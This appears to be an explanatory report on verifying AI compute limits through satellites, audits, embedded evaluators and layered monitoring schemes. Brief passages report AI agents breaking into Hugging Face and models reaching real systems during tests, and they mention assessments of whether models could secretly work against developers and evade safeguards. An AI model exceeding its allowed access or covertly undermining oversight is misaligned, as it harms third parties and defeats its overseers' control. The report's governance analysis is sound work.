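A site with 10,000 chips, just large enough for reliable detection, would pass the 10^26 FLOP limit in about 290 days at the speed in the worked example. A satellite search would therefore have a reasonable chance of finding an undisguised site that could exceed the limit within a year. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set their strictest limits between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and the choice greatly affects the search. The table assumes that each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses one kilowatt.

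| Limit on one training run | Chips that could reach it in a year | Power | Appearance from above, if undisguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 79 MW | A large industrial site with conspicuous cooling |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 8 MW | Slightly below the size at which detection is reliable |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 0.8 MW | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 0.08 MW | Like a container with air conditioning |

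Newer chips do more work for each unit of electricity, which moves every row of the table towards smaller sites.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. An AI data centre uses a lot of power day and night, whereas an office uses much less at night, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of other businesses use a comparable amount of power. The records can still help to check a suspicion. For example, a 10 MW electricity bill for a small building with an ordinary roof would give inspectors a reason to visit.

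### Ten ways to look

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and groups them by whose cooperation they need. For each, it gives a similar practice that governments or companies already use.

| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | What it could reveal | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Nobody's | Large buildings, heat and cooling equipment | The IAEA uses satellite images to plan inspections |
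| Whistleblowers | An insider's | Sites or training runs known to staff | Rewards for reporting financial fraud in the US |
| Energy monitoring | Nobody's, if done by espionage | Large, steady use of electricity | Economists check growth figures against energy use |
| Customs data | Nobody's | Imports of chips beyond what declared sites need | US checks on foreign buyers of weapons |
| Financial intelligence | Banks' | Large purchases of AI hardware | Banks' reports of suspicious transactions |
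| Data centre inspections | The inspected state's | Number and type of chips, signs of tampering, logs | Nuclear arms inspections |
| Chip factory inspections | The inspected state's | How many chips a factory makes, and which kind | Inspections of chemical plants |
| Developer inspections | The inspected state's | Code, training records, what staff say in interviews | Nuclear safeguards inspections |
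| Chip location tracking | Chipmakers' | Chips that have moved | Tracking of prescription drugs |
| Reporting by the chip | Chipmakers' | Forbidden types of use | Nvidia chips that detected cryptocurrency mining |

These precedents show that comparable methods exist, but they don't establish that the methods would work for AI. Economists who compare a country's growth with its electricity use are looking for a discrepancy in a national total, which is a very different task from finding one building. Wasil and colleagues themselves expect rough energy measurements to reveal only large violations.

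**Registries and supply records** rely on the small number of companies involved in making AI chips. These include TSMC, the three suppliers of the fast memory that the chips need, and ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a data centre could compare the chips in the racks with a register like the one that Shavit's scheme requires, and signal timing could confirm the rough location of chips that are switched on.

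A site with 10,000 chips would hold only 0.05% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, so a registry that was 99.9% accurate could miss two such sites. Customs and bank records could help explain a gap, for instance by showing that a small trading company had bought far more servers than it could use, but these records exist only where someone made a declared sale.

**Insiders** can reveal things that instruments don't measure, such as a project's purpose or a second set of books. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the three shared $83 million.

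An employee of a secret state project would face much greater danger than a banker, and might have no safe way to contact a foreign inspectorate. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors interview staff regularly, so that talking to an inspector is not in itself suspicious. A small site also employs fewer people who could report it.

**Inspections** provide the most detailed evidence, but they require access, which the inspected side can refuse. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors counted the warheads on selected missiles and the weapons on bombers. They carried out more than 300 inspections between 2011 and March 2020, when the pandemic stopped them, and inspections never resumed. In January 2023 the US government reported that it could no longer certify that Russia was complying, mainly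 because Russia had refused to let inspectors return.

New START inspectors made up to 18 visits a year to a short list of declared bases. At that rate, visiting every data centre above 10 MW once would take between 19 and 74 years, if the estimate of their number is right. Stationing inspectors permanently at the largest sites and choosing which others to visit at random would help.

The closest precedent for inspecting an undeclared site is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which any member state can demand at short notice if it suspects another of a violation. No state did so between 1997, when the convention took effect, and 2022. The right may have deterred some violations, but the absence of requests also suggests that governments hesitate to make a public accusation that an inspection might fail to confirm. They might still hesitate if their evidence were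 a satellite image of an unusual cooling system.

### Does the search for hidden sites fail first?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, detecting hidden sites will be the first of the three problems to become impossible to solve. The satellite evidence supports the claim that detection will become impossible, though not that it will happen first. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, the smallest site worth finding would look like a supermarket.

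They are too optimistic about monitored sites, though. They argue that a lower limit alone does not make these sites harder to check, because the verifier monitors each chip individually. But every monitor leaves something unexplained. In the worked example, a run of 10^26 FLOP used 8% of the annual chip-hours of a company with 100,000 chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 0.08%, so a power reading that leaves 5.9% of the chips' capacity unexplained could not rule it out. Monitoring therefore also weakens as the limit falls, and it might fail for very large companies while satellites can still find the sites of small ones.

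Koopmanschap and Barten have a fallback that preserves their ranking. At a known site, the verifier can insist that the operator switch off any chips whose work it cannot explain, and can then confirm that they stay off. This might mean closing services that millions of people use, and a government could well refuse. But the search for hidden sites has no equivalent fallback, because nobody can switch off a site they have not found.

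That search could become even harder if developers train on scattered hardware, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes as increasingly feasible. One such training run, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. If developers could train frontier models this way, no single building would have to use 10 MW. Ansari considers this the most serious sceptical argument about monitoring compute and thinks frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade.

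The main reply is that the search could be limited to chips that existed when an agreement began, if the agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking is feasible now because few companies make the parts and a secret factory for advanced chips would be much larger and more conspicuous than a secret data centre. In the worst case, governments could stop production at any factory that refused to cooperate. Partly for this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten do not recommend devoting most research to detection, where progress may be harder than on the other two problems.

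They assume in their reply that the tracking works and that each state can confirm that the other is doing it, a question they leave open. The reply also covers only specialised AI chips, not the graphics cards in home computers. The existing stock keeps growing until tracking starts. After that, the hidden part would shrink as chips broke down, since the owner could not openly buy replacements. But better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If a third of the hidden chips failed while the compute needed fell by half, the owner could do more with the remaining chips than with the original hidden stock at the start.

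## Audits, disclosures and certificates

A power meter can show that a cluster is busy, but not what a project was for or who approved it. To find that out, a verifier has to read the company's records and talk to its staff. The company writes the records and employs the staff, so the reliability of this evidence is limited by how freely the verifier can choose which records to read and which staff to interview.

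### Four ways to back a claim

A company that publishes a report on its own safety tests is making a self-declaration. In an independent audit, an outsider compares the company's statement with the records behind it. Certification adds a published standard and a body with authority to judge whether the company meets it. In a legal inspection, the company breaks the law if it refuses to cooperate with officials.

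| | Who checks | With what access | Against which standard | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The company's own staff | Potentially everything | Often the company's own policy | The company |
| Independent audit | An outside firm or non-profit | Whatever the contract allows | Criteria agreed beforehand | The company |
| Certification | An authorised body | The records and interviews it needs to judge against the standard | A published standard | The company |
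| Legal inspection | Officials, or experts they appoint | Whatever the law lets them demand | The law | The public |

A certificate can be accurate without covering what its readers want to know. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate under this standard. The certificate certifies that Anthropic had a suitable management system, within the scope that the certifier examined, but not that any particular model is safe. Anthropic's finding in 2026 that its models had reached real systems during three test runs therefore did not contradict the certificate.

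The word "audited" can also mean different amounts of work. For reasonable assurance, accountants check enough to state that a report is right in all important respects. For limited assurance, they check less and state only that they noticed nothing wrong. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage of the auditing organisation AVERI and colleagues proposed a similar four-level scale for AI. The lowest level is an assessment over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that should withstand deliberate deception. They recommended the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. By their account, audits in the near future will not be able to rule out deliberate deception.

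### Accounting for every chip-hour

One kind of audit is relevant to the completeness problem in the worked example. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report what they use their compute for and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI. He rates his confidence in the argument as "medium".

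Lifland wants auditors to measure the compute that companies use for research as well as training, because he thinks limiting training runs alone would not be enough. If companies had to delay a large run but could continue their research, they would accumulate better methods. They could then advance suddenly once they got approval for the run, and others could steal the methods in the meantime.

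Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this would work:

1. **Log.** The company records every job with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, it also records the code, the data sets, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a job that serves customers, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether it later trains on the conversation. It keeps the conversation itself unless the customer's contract forbids this.
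2. **Classify.** The company converts the hours of different chips into a common unit. It then sorts the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that do not, using both AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much compute stood idle.
3. **Publish.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the totals for each category, its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as not advancing capabilities. It picks these at random, with larger projects more likely to appear.
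4. **Verify.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Their example of a company that is not slowing down looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that advances capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% |
| Serving customers, all other use | 19% |
| Software that watches for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
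| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows total 66%, which is the share of compute going into more capable AI. In a second example, where the company has agreed to slow down, that share is 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

The ratio used to convert between chips can noticeably change these shares. Suppose a company does research on 40,000 new chips and serves customers with 60,000 H100s. If one new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes 62.5% of the compute. If it counts as two, research takes 57%. Both ratios could be defensible, because a chip's advantage depends on the job and the number format. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they used, so that readers can at least redo the calculation.

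### The visible chips and the others

Lifland splits the audit into two tasks. Auditors have to confirm that the compute they can see was used as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. These tasks correspond to correctness and completeness in nuclear safeguards.

For the first task, the auditors can start by checking that the logged jobs and idle time add up to the total chip-hours available. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the jobs and idle time come to only 31 million, the company has to explain the remaining 2.6 million. The auditors can then pick jobs from the log, read their code, question the people who ran them, and have some of the work rerun.

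Auditors need to check idle time as carefully as jobs. If 7% of that company's compute stood idle all year, the idle time would total 61 million chip-hours, close to the 69 million needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Logs cannot prove that a chip was idle, but power meter readings can come close, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

For the second task, the auditors can compare the log with purchase records, leases and bills from cloud providers, and look for undeclared sites using the physical methods already described. Financial auditors do something similar when they search for debts that a company has left off its books. But a chip that a subsidiary bought abroad under another name may not appear in any record the auditors see.

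Lifland argues that almost every rule meant to slow AI development depends on both tasks, including rules that do not mention compute. For example, a rule might forbid a company from using a new model internally until some weeks after finishing it. To check this, auditors would have to know about all of the company's internal jobs and confirm that none ran the model. The argument is convincing for rules about what a company must not run, but less so for a rule that a company must publish its test results, because an evaluator could check that without an inventory of chips.

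### An error of 6%

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to get round it. They argue that extra audit measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is a forecast rather than a trial result, so it should carry less weight than the measured error rates for power monitoring.

If the 6% error means 6% of all the company's compute, the audit's usefulness depends on the rule. If the rule limits single training runs, the error matters more for larger companies, as with the unexplained chip-hours in the worked example. If the rule caps capabilities research at 20% of compute, a company reporting exactly 20% might actually be using 26%, nearly a third more than allowed. That is still far below the 66% in the first example, so the audit could show whether a company had slowed down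 drastically, but it could not enforce the exact cap.

Deciding which research the cap should cover is harder. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and admit that they cannot give a precise definition. A project that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably might make it both safer and more useful. Two honest auditors could read the same code and classify the project differently, and no measurement would show which was right.

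They reply that the exact definition hardly matters as long as nothing outside the capabilities category can advance capabilities much. Their broad definition helps ensure this, but it also discourages some safety research. The line between categories matters more, however, once a cap applies. In the first example, only 4% of compute goes to other research, so even if the company had misclassified all of it, the total would rise only from 66% to 70%. In the second, 29% of compute goes neither to capabilities nor to customers, and the company has a reason to move projects into that part.

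*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from the same group, the AI Futures Project, discusses a rule that would let companies advance faster if they made a strong case that it was safe. It describes such a rule as ideal if governments apply it well, but vulnerable to incompetent or malicious ones because assessing risk is subjective. Counting chip-hours is much less subjective, though sorting them by purpose brings back some subjectivity. Publishing descriptions of 30 randomly chosen projects is a sensible way to let outsiders judge whether the company sorted its chip-hours fairly.

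Dean and Larsen also want false reports to have consequences. They suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework required by SB 53, a 2025 California law, and later in their financial reports. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, which is little for a large AI company, whereas executives who mislead investors risk much more. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves. They acknowledge that executives might still lie or staff might hide something from them.

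### What the White House accord promises

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an agreement usually called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to keep them from breaking into other systems. According to The Tribune, which cites the copy Trump posted, the companies also agreed to work with "independent auditors". A committee of each company's board is to review progress.

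The administration announced no means of enforcement, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports. ("Morally binding" was Trump's own description.) On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes from a White House statement:

- **By 31 December 2026,** the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how they will introduce internal controls.
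- **By 31 January 2027,** they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

An outsider can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor or whether a committee has met, but it is harder to check whether the controls work. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor, yet give it a narrow question and limited access. The committee would depend largely on what the company's staff and the auditor told it, and even its first meeting is only a goal. The accord is therefore best understood as a promise to create the conditions for an audit, and it leaves the quality of the audit to each company.

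### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories had already made more specific promises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, independent evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic began this arrangement in October with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The public has to trust the evaluators, but no longer has to rely on the company alone.

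Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models, so it still has to rely on what Anthropic tells it about anything that only those would reveal.

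Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. A favourable report from an evaluator that needs approval is weaker evidence than one from METR, because readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one.

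OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the assignments, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes them, with restrictions reported by Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The publisher of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI.)

| Assessor | What it examines | Main restriction or qualification |
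|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to and can withhold information, for example to protect trade secrets |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | It sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
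| Goodfire | How models behave during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish |

Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's outside assessors have less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says interviews matter because staff can point out what outsiders have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

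Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes a position between the two. He welcomes the voluntary programme and considers the partners credible, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right. Apollo could find evidence that a safeguard fails, and such a finding would be credible because OpenAI would not benefit from it. A report of no problems would be less informative, since OpenAI had influenced what Apollo could see. None of the four assignments is an inventory of OpenAI's chips or an account of what they do, so any claim about the company's total compute remains a self-declaration.

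Time limits what evaluators can establish even when the company cooperates. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. An auditor of a compute log with millions of entries would face the same problem.

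Evidence from people also depends on whether they feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But interviews are less useful if employees even suspect that they could be fired for speaking candidly, which is why METR has asked developers to allow private interviews.

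### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes their relationship with these evaluators as lopsided, with no uniform rules and possible conflicts of interest. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report might not be invited back, and few other companies have frontier models to evaluate.

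Pollution control offers good evidence that this arrangement distorts results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors found 7% of plants above the legal limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% were.

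The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

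The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Some would be easy to copy. AI companies could pay into a common fund that an independent body distributes, which would also partly answer CNBC's question of how small non-profits can pay for this work. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organisations have the necessary skills. Repeat measurements would work better for a compute log, where a second auditor can recount the chip-hours, than for an opinion about whether a model is aligned.

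The safeguards for auditors' independence are mostly promises for now. Anthropic states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that auditors of AI systems register with a state agency, which would also collect complaints about them. A register would help customers and regulators identify bad auditors, but it would not change who pays the auditors.

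Another Californian bill from 2025, SB 813, would originally have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate could have used it as a defence if sued over injury or damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, so the protection would have depended on how strictly the attorney general supervised these bodies. The certifier would have checked the developer's precautions, but courts and the public would have had to trust that those precautions were adequate and that the developer kept to them after the certifier left.

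### What the law can compel

SB 53, the California law in which Dean and Larsen would place their disclosures, relies mainly on self-declaration. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on how they apply it to new models. They must also state how far they involved outside evaluators, but need not involve any. The law forbids materially false statements about these matters and protects employees who report serious dangers, but nobody routinely checks whether developers' statements are true.

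Amodei wants legislation to go further. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei's proposals include risk reports that independent auditors check, and evaluators with employee-like access. Amodei also argues that complying with such a law should not protect a company from lawsuits, whereas SB 813 offered that protection.

Mowshowitz supports audited reports but doubts that a law could specify them well enough to stop a company from complying with the wording but not the purpose. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy. Having two documents is not deceptive in itself, since a company may set itself stricter rules than the law requires. But an auditor who confirms that Anthropic follows its framework must specify which one.

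The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and information. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information or refusing access.

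Until the Commission opens such an inquiry, it relies largely on what providers tell it. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider calculates the training compute itself and must notify the Commission when a model reaches that threshold. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, and its scientific advisers can alert it to one, but both need some reason to suspect that the provider's number is wrong or missing. The duties apply only to models that a provider places on the European market, so the Commission may never learn of a model that a company trains in secret and uses only for its own research.

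## Combining the evidence in one scheme

A regulator who relies only on a company's documents can miss a model trained in secret, and so can an engineer who relies only on a power meter at a known site. A complete scheme combines several kinds of evidence, so that keeping a violation out of one does not keep it out of the others.

### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's job into four tasks:

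- **Accuracy:** the declared work happened as declared.
- **Compliance:** the declared work obeyed the rule. A company can fail here while telling the truth, for instance by openly declaring a data set with prohibited biological sequences and hoping that nobody notices them.
- **Use of known clusters:** the declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- **Hidden clusters:** no large undeclared clusters exist.

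A sensible violator will exploit the task that the verifier does worst. Suppose a scheme would catch a violation with 95% probability in the first three tasks, but would find a hidden cluster with only 40% probability. The violator would build a hidden cluster, and the scheme would have about a 40% chance of catching it, even if its checks on declared training runs improved.

### Six layers of evidence

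Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a set of similar methods that together cover all four tasks, so that each layer could in principle verify compliance alone.

**Security features in the AI chips** would make each chip sign a certificate for every job, recording the code, the data and the result. With ordinary attestation, an owner can withhold a report, so Baker and colleagues want locked firmware that the owner cannot stop from issuing certificates. This evidence comes from inside the chip, so it could eventually be more precise than any outside measurement. But this layer has the worst security problems. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This layer still needs openly vetted designs, chipmakers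 willing to adopt them, and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design.

**Network taps** record the data passing between chips or servers, and would still work if somebody forged the chips' certificates. The strongest taps need redesigned hardware because the fastest links are proprietary or packaged together with the chips. Taps placed further away would miss some of the traffic. The company would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. Even then, researchers cannot yet show from the traffic that nothing else ran.

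**Analog sensors** measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Baker and colleagues pair them with reruns. The reruns check the declared jobs, and the sensors show whether the chips did much more than those jobs required. Sensors also help where taps cannot read encrypted traffic, because encryption does not hide power use. But they are less precise, and close monitoring might take one sensor per chip, or millions in all. One per server rack would be cheaper but cruder. Researchers still need good estimates of how fast competent code would run on a given cluster, tests for data designed to fool a rerun, and tamper-proof server enclosures.

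Whistleblower programmes can expose sites that have no monitoring instruments. Employees would see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the verifier regularly. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, so hiding a project of that size would mean keeping many people quiet. These programmes need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that uses a small, loyal and closely watched team. The number of possible witnesses will fall if AI agents take over engineers' work.

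**Interviews** can reveal a violation even when no employee wants to report it, because people who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other. A list of permitted questions would protect unrelated secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because they could be abused.

**National intelligence** means spies, intercepted communications and cyber operations. It needs no cooperation, so it still works when a state turns inspectors away. The United States and China already have agencies for this. Smaller countries could rely on each rival to watch the other, but a third country would find it hard to check the evidence.

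Satellite images, financial audits and 13 other methods could supplement these layers. Baker and colleagues consider them too limited or too easy to evade to form separate layers, but evading one can create another way to be caught. For example, a state that hid a data centre under water might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, and an employee there could reveal the project.

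### Why independence matters

Suppose each of two layers misses a violation 20% of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both miss it with probability

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Now suppose that both rely on keys from the same chipmaker, and that the cheat has a 10% chance of stealing the keys and defeating both layers at once. Each layer still misses 20% of violations overall, which means that it misses about 11% when the keys are safe. The probability that both miss is then

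0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.11 ≈ 0.11,

or almost three times as high. A third layer of the same quality would reduce the 4% to 0.8% if it was independent. If it used the same keys, it would reduce the 11% only to about 10%, because no number of such layers helps once the keys are gone.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", which somewhat overstates their independence. Taps and sensors may both send their data to the same trusted cluster for analysis, in which case anyone who corrupts that cluster defeats both. Whistleblowing and interviews are both less effective when the team is small and loyal.

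The human and technical layers have less in common, and people can also protect the technology. Someone with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design normally takes several approvals and leaves a paper trail. If a state secretly weakened a chip, some of the people involved would therefore know about it.

Harack and colleagues propose running two systems in parallel, one based on confidential computing and the other on network taps. Stealing a chipmaker's keys would defeat only the first. But both systems need the neutral data centre and close inspection of the hardware, so they are not fully independent.

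### Which agreements could states verify?

Harack and colleagues judge several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now or after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
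| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They reached these judgements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms quickly reduce the compute needed, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties cover even that work. The "yes" for data centres is therefore a strong claim, although it rests on analysis, not a working system.

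Weapons are harder to check than data centres because they move and the states that own them have good reason to keep them secret. Inspectors can seal a server hall and return to it next month, but by then a drone may be at sea with different software. A rival who examined the software closely enough to verify compliance would also learn how to defeat the drone.

### Access instead of technology

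Scher and Thiergart argue that if governments need an agreement before the technology is ready, inspectors with enough access can often replace the missing devices. If chips cannot yet prove their location securely, inspectors can count them and install cameras. If no secure processor can classify a job, an inspector can read the code. Inspectors could also read the code once, while recording the power use of approved jobs, and later check only that the power use still matches. In an emergency, the operator can unplug the chips.

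Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a chip register and physical inspections would take less than a year to set up, reruns one to five years, and FlexHEGs two to five. They estimated one to four years for chips that can run models but not train them, which would remove the need to check what each chip was doing. The market for chips specialised for inference has grown since then, but MIRI warns that a determined state might still manage to train models on them.

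The three reports agree that compute is the right thing to count and that most of the technical tools need more research. They differ on how soon a scheme could work. Harack and colleagues expect verifiable rules for data centres within a few years of serious effort, and Scher and Thiergart think states could start almost at once if they allowed enough access. Baker and colleagues set no date and think cheats could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their scheme also includes three layers based on people, whereas Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rest on such evidence alone.

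None of them gives a total cost. The $120 billion for new chips would be needed only if the existing ones prove too insecure, and external devices could avoid much of it. Research spending has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEGs in 2024, and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general. The main drawback of Scher and Thiergart's scheme is the access it gives inspectors, who may see code that a state would rather hide. Harack and colleagues would also inspect and monitor all the hardware, but would let only the neutral data centre process the secret data.

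The agreement between the three reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because Miles Brundage co-wrote two of them, Aaron Scher co-wrote a different pair, and all three rely on expert judgement rather than trials of a full scheme. Trials of some parts have begun. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing, which described this work jointly with Amodo, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which should make its results more informative than another estimate.

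### The 10^26 FLOP claim from start to finish

The company with 100,000 chips claims that it did no training run above 10^26 FLOP this year. It and the verifier first agree that a run includes any later training that continues from the same weights, and that the claim covers subsidiaries and contractors.

Of the 69 million chip-hours that a forbidden run needs, the verifier allows half, about 35 million, for known chips and the other half for hidden ones. Inspectors count the registered chips, and cameras and signed location reports show whether the chips stay where they are. The company then accounts for the 876 million chip-hours available. The figures below are invented, including the amounts left unexplained:

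| Declared use | Chip-hours | Main evidence | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five training runs | 104 million | Commitments made at the time, reruns of random segments, timing of the reruns | 5 million |
| Serving customers | 600 million | Signed reports on the software and model, recorded traffic, reruns of sampled replies | 18 million |
| Smaller research jobs | 120 million | Job logs, an auditor's sample, interviews | 6 million |
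| Idle time | 52 million | Power readings, signed reports | 1 million |
| **Total** | **876 million** | | **30 million** |

The reruns also confirm that the largest of the five training runs took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and a company could pad its claimed chip time by overstating this repetition. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP for which the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. If the company claimed 50% extra time for repetition on all five runs, it would gain 52 million chip-hours, so the verifier has to estimate how much repetition the work needed.

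Serving customers leaves the most hours unexplained. Energy readings alone are not enough to check those hours, since nearly two forbidden runs could go undetected at a site of this size. Limiting the connections between groups of chips would help, because a group of 128 chips working alone all year could reach only about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the limit holds and the groups cannot usefully train together, the verifier does not need to explain every hour.

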